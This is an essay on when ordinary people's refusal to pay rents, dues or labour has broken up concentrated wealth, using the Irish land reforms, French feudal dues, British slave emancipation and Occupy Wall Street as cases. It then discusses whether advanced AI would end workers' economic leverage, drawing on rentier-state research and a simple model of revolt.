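*Who Revolts?* (2019), by Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig, classifies opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006 by the social groups that dominated them. Countries were more likely to become democratic after movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle classes than after other movements. The result for industrial workers held up under almost every check, while the result for the middle classes was mixed. Workers may succeed because they can stop production, but they also tend to have unions, live close together and want a democracy that would let them tax the rich. The data can't fully separate these reasons.

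In *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2018), the sociologist Adaner Usmani tried to isolate the effect of ordinary people's "disruptive capacity" on democracy. He estimated that capacity in many countries over more than a century, using the share of people who worked in industries such as manufacturing, mining and transport, where stoppages do most damage. Democracy tended to advance where that share was large and to lag where landlords were powerful. The share measures what workers could have done, whether or not they went on strike. It also changes slowly and alongside schooling and the growth of cities, so the size of its separate effect remains uncertain.

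Nearly all of this research measures changes of government or of voting rights, and owners can keep their property through either. Hume observed that power and property can stay in different hands for several ages. Chenoweth and Stephan count the 1986 Philippine uprising, which removed Ferdinand Marcos, as a success. The next year, voters elected a Congress full of landowning families, and in 1988 it passed a land reform that let large estates give their workers shares in a company instead of land. One estate that did so belonged to the family of Corazon Aquino, whom the uprising had made president.

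## When refusal has reduced concentrated wealth

In 1870, about 3 per cent of Irish farmers owned the land they worked. By 1916 about 63 per cent did, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *Ireland's land questions*. Tenants' refusal to pay rent contributed to this change, as did falling prices and heavy government borrowing. Other owners have lost entire kinds of property, such as feudal dues and slaves, while some protesters have changed what people say about wealth without changing who has it. We can compare these cases by asking which claim people stopped accepting, who refused, whether the elite split, whether the state kept enforcing the claim, whether the owners received compensation, and who held the assets later.

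### Why Irish tenants stopped paying

In *Competing forms of cooperation*, McLaughlin counts 32,614 owners of more than an acre of Irish land in 1875–76, and more than 533,000 farms. Many estates dated from the confiscations of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which Irish people had resented ever since. Yet for a generation after the famine of the 1840s, most tenants paid their rent. Between 1860 and 1877, landlords evicted tenants from an average of only 15 in every 10,000 farms a year, and farm prices seem to have risen faster than rents.

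Many tenants also thought the farm was partly theirs. Under a custom that was strongest in the northern province of Ulster, a landlord charged less than the market rent, let the tenant stay as long as he paid, and let him sell his right to occupy the farm to the next tenant when he left. The custom treated the tenant almost as a second owner, although the landlord was the only owner in law. Guinnane and Miller (1995), in *The Limits to Land Reform*, call this an awkward co-proprietorship.

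Then bad weather ruined several harvests, and cheap American grain pushed prices down. The value of Irish farm output fell from £48.3 million in 1876 to £37.2 million in 1879. At first, tenants objected less to landlords owning the land than to their demanding full rent in a bad year. Tenants had also become used to better times, and the historian James Donnelly argued that rising prosperity, rather than the deepest poverty, had prepared the way for the revolt.

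### Rent strikes and boycotts

The campaign began with a public meeting at Irishtown in County Mayo on 20 April 1879. *Land War of 1879 to 1882* attributes its strength to a coalition of radical and constitutional nationalists, who led the farmers. Within five months the campaign had a national organisation, the Land League, whose president, Charles Stewart Parnell, was a landlord.

Shopkeepers and larger farmers were over-represented among the League's members. Shopkeepers had a practical reason to join, because tenants who paid less rent could pay their debts and keep buying. Michael Davitt, one of the founders, claimed half a million members, though many never paid their subscriptions. Much of the League's money came from the United States.

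The League made refusal safer by giving evicted families legal help, food and clothing. It also tried to stop landlords from replacing them, by urging neighbours to shun anyone who took an evicted family's farm. In 1880, people in Mayo shunned Captain Charles Boycott, a land agent whose name became the word for the tactic. His labourers left and local shops would not serve him. About fifty volunteers came from Ulster to harvest his crops, and around a thousand soldiers and police guarded the volunteers. By a common estimate, the authorities spent £10,000 to save crops worth £500, which they could hardly have done for thousands of farms.

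Some tenants joined out of fear of their neighbours. Counties with more League meetings also had more agrarian crime, with a correlation of about 0.75 in 1879. About half of the recorded offences were threatening letters, and fewer than one in a hundred were murder or manslaughter. The correlation can't show whether the League encouraged the crimes, as its enemies said, or whether both were most common in the counties where people were angriest.

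The state kept enforcing landlords' claims. The eviction rate rose from 9 per 10,000 farms in 1877 to 99 in 1882, partly because more tenants could not pay and partly because landlords were fighting back. But even at that peak, landlords evicted tenants from only about one farm in a hundred that year.

### The rent courts of 1881

In 1881, William Gladstone's Liberal government banned the League and imprisoned Parnell, but it also conceded much of what the tenants wanted. That year's Land Act gave them security of tenure as long as they paid their rent, the right to sell their interest in the farm, and a "fair" rent that a court would set for 15 years. From prison, the League's leaders called on tenants to pay no rent at all. Most ignored them, since a court was likely to reduce their rent at no risk to them. A further act in 1882 cleared many of the arrears from the rent strikes.

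*Capitalising on the Irish Land Question* (Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin, 2015) reports that the courts cut rents by about 20 per cent on 377,400 farms, and later by a further 19.5 per cent on 139,094 of them. The cuts transferred wealth from landlords to tenants without changing who owned the land. Guinnane and Miller give the example of a farmer who paid £20 a year in rent. A 20 per cent cut saved him £4 a year for as long as it lasted, and at 3 per cent interest a permanent saving of £4 a year is worth £133.

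Part of the reduction would have happened without the League, because farm prices kept falling in the 1880s and 1890s and would have lowered market rents. English landowners also had to accept lower rents in those decades, although they faced no comparable movement. The Irish tenants certainly gained a rule that moved decisions about rent from landlords to courts, which seem to have cut rents whether they were high or low.

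### How the state bought out the landlords

Earlier acts had offered tenants loans to buy their farms, but at first the loans covered only part of the price, which excluded most tenants. The Wyndham Act of 1903 made sales attractive to both landlords and tenants. The table shows the figures for a farm with an original rent of £100, using the average rent cut from a first court hearing and the average price under the Act. That price was about 22.5 times the yearly rent.

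| Stage | Tenant pays | Landlord receives |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1881 Act | £100 a year | £100 a year |
| After a first court hearing | £80 a year | £80 a year |
| After a sale under the 1903 Act | £58.50 a year for about 68 years | £1,800 at once, plus a bonus |

The tenant's payments fell by more than a quarter as soon as he bought his farm, and his family would eventually own it outright. To match his reduced rent, the landlord needed to earn 4.4 per cent on £1,800, a higher return than safe government bonds paid. A share of a £12 million government bonus helped close the gap, as did the end of the costs and arrears of collecting rent. Landlords could also sell their own home farms to the state and buy them back with a cheap loan, which let many pay off expensive mortgages.

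The arrangement worked because the British government could borrow far more cheaply than any farmer. It guaranteed special land bonds, and by 1913 the Post Office Savings Bank held 44 per cent of them, so people with small deposits funded much of the purchase. If three-quarters of the tenants on an estate agreed to buy, the rest had to buy or leave.

Later governments compelled the remaining landlords to sell. The land acts up to the 1930s financed the purchase of almost 15 million of the island's 21 million acres.

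The farmers then benefited from a second refusal. In 1932 the government of the newly independent Irish Free State stopped passing their repayments to Britain, and the next year it halved what they owed. Britain retaliated with tariffs on Irish livestock. In 1938 it settled for a single payment of £10 million, which left British taxpayers paying for much of the land the farmers had bought. Mc Carthy (2017), in *From landlord to rentier*, estimates that the settlement wrote off almost £115 million of debt.

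### What refusal contributed, and who gained

Historians disagree about whether agitation produced the 1903 Act. By then the new United Irish League was leading the protests. Fergus Campbell attributes the Act to the League's campaign, while Paul Bew argues that Wyndham was not under pressure from it and hoped to settle the Irish question for good. Mc Carthy also points to Wyndham's ambition and the landlords' need for a dignified way out of their debts. Representatives of the landlords and tenants had agreed on the outline of a purchase scheme at a conference in Dublin the previous winter.

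The case that refusal forced the concession is stronger for 1881 than for 1903, but the first concession made the second easier. Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin consider the earlier rent cuts crucial to landlords' willingness to sell. The sitting tenants were also the only people willing to buy. Even in 1926, bankers reported that a lender who seized a farm would struggle to sell it because of social pressure on buyers. The state enforced landlords' titles to the end, but those titles were worth less because outsiders were afraid to buy them.

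The land went to people who already had farms. Guinnane and Miller found that the reforms hardly changed how land was divided among farmers. A man who farmed 15 acres came to own them, while landless labourers generally got nothing. Wealth became much less concentrated, but the poorest people in the countryside gained least.

The landlords still had money after their estates were gone, and in the early years their investments often brought in more than their rents had. The Duke of Leinster's family had £546,829 left after death duties in 1922, mostly in investments that paid a fixed income. Mc Carthy calculates that if the trustees had maintained the 1922 income in real terms, inflation would have used up the whole sum by 1978. This is a model rather than a record of what the family spent, but it suggests that inflation could wipe out a compensated owner's wealth, which the tenants had not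 done.

The settlement also did not stop ownership from becoming concentrated again in another form. McLaughlin's essay *The Return of the Land Question in Modern Ireland* (2026) reports that the number of Irish landlords with more than 100 tenancies grew by almost 70 per cent between 2023 and early 2026.

### Feudal dues in France

French peasants in 1789 owed their lords payments in cash and crops, fees when land changed hands, and in some places unpaid labour. In July, rumours that nobles had hired brigands to attack the countryside set off a panic. Peasants in several regions broke into manor houses and burned the registers that recorded what they owed, which was a fairly direct way to cancel claims that depended on those records.

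On the night of 4 August, liberal nobles in the National Assembly proposed giving up many of their privileges, and the Assembly soon declared that it had destroyed the feudal regime entirely. However, it abolished without compensation the dues that came from personal servitude, but treated dues attached to land as property, which peasants would have to buy out. In 1790 it set the price at 20 times the yearly value for dues paid in money and 25 times for dues paid in crops.

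Peasants had understood that the dues were gone. Few peasants bought them out, many stopped paying, and local officials often could not or would not enforce payment. In August 1792 the legislature abolished the dues unless a lord could produce the original title, and in July 1793 it abolished the rest without compensation. In *The Abolition of Feudalism* (1996), the sociologist John Markoff matched thousands of rural revolts to the laws of these years. He found that each new law encouraged peasants to demand more, and each wave of revolt led legislators to pass a more radical law.

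Lords lost the dues but could keep their land, unless they fled abroad or the revolutionaries condemned them. The state also seized the Church's estates and auctioned them, mostly to better-off buyers. Peasants who owned their plots gained a good deal, but a tenant farmer's landlord might raise the rent by roughly the amount of the abolished tithe.

### Slave emancipation in the British colonies

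Under slavery, the law treated people as property. By the early 1830s, much of the British public no longer accepted this. Campaigners had organised boycotts of slave-grown sugar since the 1790s, and more than a million people signed petitions for abolition in 1833.

Enslaved people refused more directly and at far greater risk. After Christmas 1831, as many as 60,000 of them in Jamaica joined a revolt that its leader, the Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe, had planned as a strike for wages. The colonial authorities crushed it within weeks and executed more than 300 people, including Sharpe. But the revolt convinced many in London that keeping slavery would mean repeated wars. The elite had also split. Evangelical politicians and many manufacturers opposed the planters, who lost some of their seats in Parliament through the 1832 Reform Act.

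Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833 and freed about 800,000 people. It paid their owners £20 million in compensation, around 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending, and paid the freed people nothing. Most of them also had to keep working for their former owners without wages for much of the week, under an "apprenticeship" system that ended in 1838. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that the cash covered about half the market value of the slaves and the forced labour covered most of the rest.

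The public no longer accepted the claim, but its holders got nearly full value for it. They had creditors in the City of London who wanted to be repaid, and allies in the House of Lords who could delay the bill. A powerful state could secure payment even for owners who had already lost everything they claimed. In Haiti, enslaved people had overthrown French rule by 1804, but in 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs to compensate the former colonists. Haiti's government agreed and had to borrow to begin paying.

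### Occupy Wall Street

On 17 September 2011, protesters against inequality and the power of banks set up camp in Zuccotti Park, near Wall Street in New York. Their slogan, "We are the 99 per cent", spread to hundreds of other cities. Police cleared the park on 15 November. The movement had chosen not to issue a list of demands, so politicians had no particular law to pass or reject.

The clearest effect was on what people talked about. The news site Politico counted the phrase "income inequality" about 90 times in American news in the week before the camp began, and almost 500 times in a week about two months later. The Pew Research Center found in December 2011 that 66 per cent of Americans saw strong conflicts between rich and poor, up from 47 per cent in 2009. But Pew had no survey from just before the protest, and high unemployment in those two years could also have contributed to the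 rise. The news count compares weeks closer to the start of the protest, but it measures journalists' attention rather than the public's beliefs.

Effects on wealth are harder to find. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1 per cent of Americans held a somewhat larger share of household wealth at the end of the decade than in 2011. Congress raised the top income tax rate in 2013, but President Obama had promised this since 2008. Former Occupy activists helped with later campaigns, including fast-food workers' strikes for higher pay, but nobody can say how those campaigns would have gone without them.

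The protesters had occupied a park that the banks did not depend on. Few of them stopped paying their debts, and bank staff went on working. One offshoot, the Rolling Jubilee, raised about $700,000 and used it to buy and cancel some $32 million of debt that lenders had already given up on. This helped the debtors but cost the lenders nothing, because they had sold the debt willingly.

### Three explanations of large falls in inequality

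In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only four things have greatly reduced inequality: wars that mobilise whole societies, violent revolutions, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics. His argument suggests that a protest camp would not change much. In wartime Japan, the share of income going to the top 1 per cent fell from about a fifth in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945. After the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, workers were scarce and wages in England rose far above their old level, even though Parliament tried to hold them down by law. This did not require people to stop believing in lordship, because landowners bid against each other for labour.

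Latin America is the best modern counterexample to Scheidel's argument. Income inequality fell in most of its countries after 2000 without a major war or revolution. Scheidel replies that it fell from a very high level, partly reversed an earlier rise, and soon slowed. Ireland is also a problem for his argument, since landlords there gave up most of the country's farmland with few deaths. He argues that peaceful land reforms have usually happened under a threat of violence, and there was some threat in Ireland. But if a threat counts as much as a war, it is hard to think of a reform that would contradict him.

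The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage agree that wars matter, but argue that this is because wars change what the public accepts as fair. *Taxing the Rich* (2016) traces top tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. Rates rose most in countries that conscripted mass armies. Britain's top rate on income went from about 8 per cent before the First World War to over 50 per cent by its end, while rates in countries that stayed out rose much less. Giving poor people the vote had made little difference by itself. Politicians at the time argued that if the state conscripted young men while others profited from the war, it was fair to "conscript" wealth as well, and Scheve and Stasavage use this argument to explain the pattern.

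The United States in the 1930s does not fit Scheve and Stasavage's argument that war leads countries to tax the rich more heavily. Congress raised the top income tax rate in peacetime, from 25 to 63 per cent in 1932 and to 79 per cent in 1936. Scheve and Stasavage can answer that the Depression struck many countries and few of them did the same. Another objection is that governments at war raise taxes because they need money. That explains why taxes rose, but not why they rose so much more steeply for the rich, which the argument from fairness does explain.

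The economist Thomas Piketty argues that politics and ideas explain more about falls in inequality than war does. *Capital and Ideology* (2019) uses Sweden as a main example. Until the early twentieth century, Swedish law gave richer men more votes, and in a few dozen rural districts one man could outvote everyone else. The Social Democrats, who led nearly every government from 1932 to 1976, used the same state to tax and redistribute. Sweden became one of the most equal countries in the world, although it fought in neither world war. Scheidel answers that Sweden armed itself and raised taxes because it feared invasion, so the wars still influenced it.

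France is the hardest case for Piketty's argument. The Revolution had proclaimed equality, and nearly all French men could vote from 1848. Yet by his figures, the richest 1 per cent of Parisians held about 55 per cent of the city's private wealth in 1780, 49 per cent in 1810 and 67 per cent in 1910. It took two world wars to reverse this. Piketty argues that French elites used the memory of 1789 to claim that the country was already equal and didn't need steep taxes. In his view, wars and crises make change possible, but what a country does with them depends on the ideas and movements it already has.

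That reply brings Piketty close to Scheve and Stasavage, and the Irish case supports combining their views. The agricultural slump hurt landlords in England as well, but in Ireland an organised movement and a rival idea of who owned the land led to courts that set rents and then to tenants buying the land. Scheidel is probably right that shocks have caused most of the destruction of great fortunes, but he is less persuasive on why owners have sometimes failed to recover them.

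### Conditions in the four cases

| Question | Ireland, from 1879 | France, 1789–93 | British slavery, to 1838 | Occupy, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that lost acceptance | Full rent, later landlordism itself | Feudal dues | Ownership of people | None in law; the wealth of the top 1 per cent |
| Who refused | Tenants, with shopkeepers' support | Peasants | Enslaved people; British petitioners and boycotters | Protesters in camps |
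| Did the elite split? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Did the state enforce? | Yes, while changing the rules | Less and less | Yes, until it changed the law | Yes |
| Compensation | Generous | Promised, then cancelled | Nearly full value | Not needed |
| Who held the assets later | Former tenants | Landholding peasants freed of dues; lords often kept land | Former owners, as cash and land | The same owners |

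In the three cases where owners lost something, the people who refused had been supplying the rent, dues or labour that made the property valuable, and part of the elite was willing to change the law. These cases don't show that such conditions are enough, because they are famous and failures under the same conditions are easier to overlook. The same problem affects the campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan counted. German peasants refused dues across a wide area in 1524 and 1525, and the princes' armies killed tens of thousands of them. In the 1850s an Irish Tenant League demanded much the same reforms as Parnell later did, helped to elect about forty members of Parliament, and broke up having achieved almost nothing.

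Large estates have also broken up where nobody refused to pay. English landowners sold a lot of land in the years around the First World War, often to their own tenants, after decades of low rents and rising death duties. A fair test would list every agricultural slump or rent strike, including the forgotten ones, and count how often landlords lost their land.

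## Whether advanced AI would end the need for ordinary people's work

Irish landlords, French lords and British slave owners got their income from people who could, at some risk, stop producing it. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, might let owners get their income from machines instead. Several writers argue that this would remove much of ordinary people's leverage and one of the reasons governments and employers have looked after them.

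### Schools, soldiers and taxpayers

In *Das Human-Kapital* (2006), the economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav argue that industrialists came to support public schools once their machines required workers who could read and calculate. They found that English members of Parliament were more likely to vote for the Education Act of 1902, which expanded secondary schooling, if the industries in their counties used more skilled labour.

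Governments had a similar interest in health because they needed fit soldiers. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, the British army rejected so many volunteers as unfit that officials began to worry about the health of the poor, and in 1906 Parliament authorised school meals for hungry children. In 1918 Parliament gave almost all adult men the vote, partly because it was hard to justify refusing it to those who had fought.

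*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to the whole relationship between states and citizens. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and this need has pushed them to educate people and widen their rights. Even tax collection depends mostly on people paying without constant force. The paper gives South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that had to invest in education and the rule of law, and became democracies about two generations later.

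The economy's need for educated workers only partly explains why governments run schools. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan on schooling, but her *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schools after civil wars, mainly to teach obedience. They feared the poor more than they needed their skills. A government that still feared its population would therefore have a reason to run schools even if the economy no longer needed educated workers.

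The argument about AI is that if machines do a job better and more cheaply than people, companies that keep employing people lose business to companies that don't. Wages then make up a shrinking share of national income, and the government collects less tax from workers and more from whoever owns the AI. Spending on schools and clinics no longer produces output, taxes or recruits, and employers lose nothing when people strike. People who own little then have only what others decide to give them.

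The first step is the hardest, because it requires machines that can lay pipes and lift patients as well as write reports. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect office work to go first and think people might still earn money from manual work until robots improve. Workers' leverage would also not fall steadily. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from earlier economic research, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. Wages rise while many tasks still need people, because machines make everything around each worker more productive, which makes him more valuable. They collapse when too many people compete for the few remaining tasks.

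During that last phase, the few people doing the remaining tasks could stop much of production, like the ten workers at a single stage of a factory. But they could use this power only if the millions of unemployed people couldn't quickly learn the work.

### Who would gain the power that workers lost

The economist Carvalho expects a small human elite to gain most from this change. He explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He argues that rich and poor have always depended on each other. Even a feudal lord, who could fight, needed peasants to grow his food and a steward to run his estate. An owner with capable robots would not need anyone. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make household robots, which then grow the family's food and cotton on its own land. Today the family sells cars and spends the profit, paying corporate, income,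 payroll and consumption taxes. After the conversion, it sells nothing and hires nobody, so there are no transactions to tax.

This family would no longer depend on the labour market, but it would still need other people to respect its title to the land and the factory. It would also need energy, metals and computer chips, which few estates could produce. Carvalho allows that the family might bypass the market only partly, or that the rich might trade such things among themselves.

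Kulveit and colleagues worry that the elite would lose control as well. A company that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers may outperform one that waits for human approval, so competition could push owners into handing over one decision after another. This could happen without anyone planning it or the AI systems rebelling. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities. Even a rich owner might then have little control, because he would no longer understand what his companies were doing.

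Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the powerful by voting or rebelling. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of the first reason once the income comes from AI. Laine, who also writes as L Rudolf L, is especially concerned that society would stop changing, even if everyone had a good income. At present, newcomers with little money can sometimes beat a rich man because he can't simply buy exceptional work. Talented people are hard to identify, and many care about something other than pay. If an owner could make as many copies of the best AI researcher or engineer as he could afford to run, he would have much less to fear from gifted outsiders, and the families that were rich when advanced AI arrived might keep their position.

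Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a shorter version of the argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (26 January 2026). He argues that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that democracy may stop working if people lose this leverage. The next month, Fortune (2026) quoted him as "somewhat uncomfortable" with the power that a few AI companies had acquired "almost by accident".

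One of Amodei's remedies is generosity. In a passage reproduced on the blog page *Soup of numbers and operations*, he says that those who gain most from AI should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power, and recalls that Rockefeller and Carnegie felt a strong obligation to society. Carvalho doubts that this sense of obligation would last, because an elite that no longer worked with or employed other people would gradually stop identifying with them. Carnegie is also an awkward example because, although he gave away most of his fortune, his company sent private guards against the strikers at Homestead.

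Most people who expect mass unemployment propose that the government tax AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the government for money, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. This would give the government more leverage over citizens and leave them with less influence over it. A basic income would protect people only as long as they kept enough political power to defend it.

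### What the revolt model implies

In the model of revolt adapted earlier from Acemoglu and Robinson, the poor win concessions by threatening to seize the economy, and their work gives them no leverage. This makes the model useful for asking what leverage they would have left if strikes no longer hurt anyone. Automation could change both of the model's main quantities, the share of income s that goes to the rich and the share m that a revolt would destroy.

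A larger share for owners makes revolt more attractive. With m at 0.4 and the poor making up nine-tenths of the population, increasing s from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the tax needed to prevent a revolt from 40 to about 57 per cent. AI's effect on m is less predictable. If rebels could capture data centres and robot factories in working order, a revolt would destroy little and the rich would have to concede more. If the owners could disable the machines remotely, a revolt might destroy nearly everything.

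Stronger defence also protects the owners, and a small extension of the model shows by how much. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability r, and that the poor are left with nothing if it fails. They can then expect r(1 − m) of national income from revolting. A revolt that was certain to succeed would give them the same amount if it destroyed this share:

1 − r(1 − m)

The table uses this "effective loss" in place of m. Average income is 1, and the rich are a tenth of the population.

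| Owners' share, s | Share destroyed, m | Chance of success, r | Effective loss | Tax needed | Each rich person has | Each poor person has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Certain | 0.4 | 40% | 4 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Certain | 0.4 | 57% | 4 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | Certain | 0.1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 14% | 7 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 in 3 | 0.8 | None | 8 | 0.22 |

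In the first two rows, owners end up with the same amount after tax. When automation raises their share but leaves the threat of revolt unchanged, a higher tax takes the whole gain. The last two rows show that owners can keep the gain if revolts usually fail. Once the effective loss reaches s, the rich need to concede nothing, and each poor person gets a third of what they would have if a revolt were certain to succeed.

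The model is too simple in making the result depend more on force than on work, because strikes have been useful to workers partly as an alternative to revolt. Workers can strike for a week over a few per cent of pay, go back to work, and do it again the next year, while rebels risk their lives and can't easily try twice. If strikes lost their effect, people would have to rely on votes for ordinary demands and on revolt for desperate ones.

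Drago and Laine don't think the threat of revolt would save people who live under autocracies. A ruler who had bought peace with welfare payments would have no economic reason to continue them, and could return to repression as soon as it cost less than the payments. They also expect AI to help governments detect and defeat uprisings.

### What oil states show

Some states, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their revenue without taxing their citizens' work. Drago and Laine treat them as the closest thing to a preview of what advanced AI could bring. By their figures, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They suggest that the curse will have begun when other countries start to rely on AI companies for revenue in the way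 these two rely on oil.

The evidence that oil harms democracy comes largely from the political scientist Michael Ross. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), he compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, after allowing for income and other differences. He offered three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax lightly and spend generously, so people demand less of them. These governments can also afford larger security forces. Finally, oil makes a country richer without moving many people into factories and offices, where they might learn new skills and organise. The third explanation is closest to the argument about AI, which would also produce wealth without bringing workers together.

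Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show what oil did to Saudi Arabia, which might have been a monarchy without oil. So they followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. In general, the countries did not, and some of their results suggested that resources had helped democracy slightly.

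Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo had averaged over two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry and collected the profit themselves. When Andersen and Ross repeated the analysis for the years since about 1980, they found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

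This reply is fairly convincing, but it weakens the analogy with AI in one respect. Oil seems to have protected dictators when the state owned it, and private companies own most of the leading AI systems. A government funded by taxes on a handful of AI companies would not need its voters' money, but it would depend heavily on those companies. Carvalho expects the companies to use this to influence what the government pays for. Most countries would not have such companies. He points out that an AI company could put its intellectual property in a tax haven, charge its foreign subsidiaries for using it, and so report little taxable profit where its customers live. Those governments would lose the income tax of displaced workers and get little in return.

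Oil money has also had very different effects in countries that received similar amounts of it. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small group around the president controlled the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

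Neither ruler needed his subjects' taxes. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. When Oman's sultan took power, he faced a long rebellion in the south. So the need for labour can't be the only reason governments care for people. But Oman's people got schools and clinics without much say in government, so they have little protection if a later sultan takes these away.

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled oil well. Before it found oil, it had honest officials and had held free elections for decades. It put the money into a public fund that Drago and Laine value at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. They cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries with strong democratic institutions did not. This suggests that the effect of new wealth depends heavily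 on the institutions a country has when the wealth arrives.

Norway is weaker evidence than optimists hope, because most Norwegian adults have jobs, their taxes still pay for much of the state, and oil platforms need crews who can strike. Nobody has yet seen a rich democracy in which most people's work has lost its value.

### Votes and pensions without work

Critics of the argument can point to people whose work the economy already does without. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich countries spend more on them than on almost any other group, because they vote in large numbers and most people think they have earned the support. Severely disabled people also keep their votes and receive support regardless of what they produce. On this view, people would keep their rights even if their labour were no longer needed, and governments would find 200 million unemployed voters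 very hard to ignore.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that today's pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work. Pensioners are also former workers and the parents of current ones. A government that stopped supporting them would anger the people who run its hospitals, power stations and army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government needed nobody's cooperation, it could take rights away more easily, and that elections might continue while officials relied on AI systems for the real decisions.

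The historical evidence for either side is limited. Italy and Germany abolished free elections between the world wars, though their governments needed workers and soldiers as much as other governments did. The need for labour did not protect democracy there, so losing that need may not determine whether democracy survives in future. The need may still have limited how badly governments could treat most of their people, and Kulveit and colleagues fear losing that protection.

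People may also support democracy because they think it right. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions have their own influence, but think material incentives prevail in the long run. Their example is ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth became more widely spread. Drago and Laine expect material incentives to prevail among modern states too, because states compete, and a country that spends heavily on people it doesn't need may fall behind one that spends the money on more AI.

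The strength of that pressure would depend on how much the spending costs relative to national income. Suppose a government spends 20 of a national income of 100 on health, schools and pensions. If advanced AI raised national income to 1,000, the same services would take up 2 per cent of it, and a country could afford them with little risk of falling behind. Even a slightly generous elite might pay that much. But Drago and Laine argue that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural stopping point. The 20 would also buy far less food and housing than it does now if AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity, as in the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

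The objection about votes is strongest while most people still have both votes and jobs. They could use that time to create a public fund like Norway's or to make an income a constitutional right. Owners could use it too. In California, the committee backed by Sergey Brin helped pass a ban on new taxes on financial assets.

### Whether owners would still need customers

Another objection is that companies must sell to somebody. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, as Kulveit and colleagues note, and people pay for most of it from their wages. If nobody earned wages, the owners of shops, car factories and streaming services would lose their customers. They might support a basic income out of self-interest.

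Owners' need for customers is a weaker reason for them to support people without jobs than it sounds. Suppose the government taxes owners 100 and gives it to people without jobs, who spend all of it in the owners' shops. The owners get their 100 back, but they have also handed over goods. If those goods cost 70 to make, the owners are 70 worse off than if they had kept the money and used the materials for themselves. They gain only when their machines and materials would otherwise stand idle, as in a deep recession.

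A carmaker's workers spend most of their wages on other companies' products, so owners who wanted mass consumption to continue would need a government to tax all owners, just as owners who fear revolt do.

Drago and Laine think the economy could eventually run without mass consumers. Companies could sell land, energy, chips and robots to one another and to governments, and the rich could pay for their own projects, such as settling Mars. National income might keep growing while production for ordinary people shrank. In their account, a landlord or an energy company could do better than ever while a café chain went out of business.

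That contrast matters politically, because most existing fortunes are not in Mars rockets or data centres. Walmart's heirs own a business that would be worth very little without millions of shoppers, and banks lose money if households can't repay their mortgages. These owners would have good reason to resist an economy that bypassed the public, even if it meant paying more tax, but they would have to act while their companies were still worth something. Divisions within the elite have often made concessions possible.

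### Work and AI in late 2026

Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years, according to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. By May 2026 he was more hopeful, and argued that companies could use AI to do more instead of employing fewer people. Fortune (2026) suggested that either he had changed his mind because of the evidence or the earlier warning had become politically damaging for his company. He and Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, endorsed some form of wage protection for displaced workers and publicly funded retraining. Dimon's model was US aid for workers who lost their jobs to trade with Mexico, though he conceded that it had failed because the benefits were too hard to get.

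Figures for labour's share of income depend on how statisticians measure it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century, while Carvalho says it has fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share in businesses outside farming at 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Most of that fall came before companies began to use current AI. Economists have blamed it on foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing market power of large companies, among other causes.

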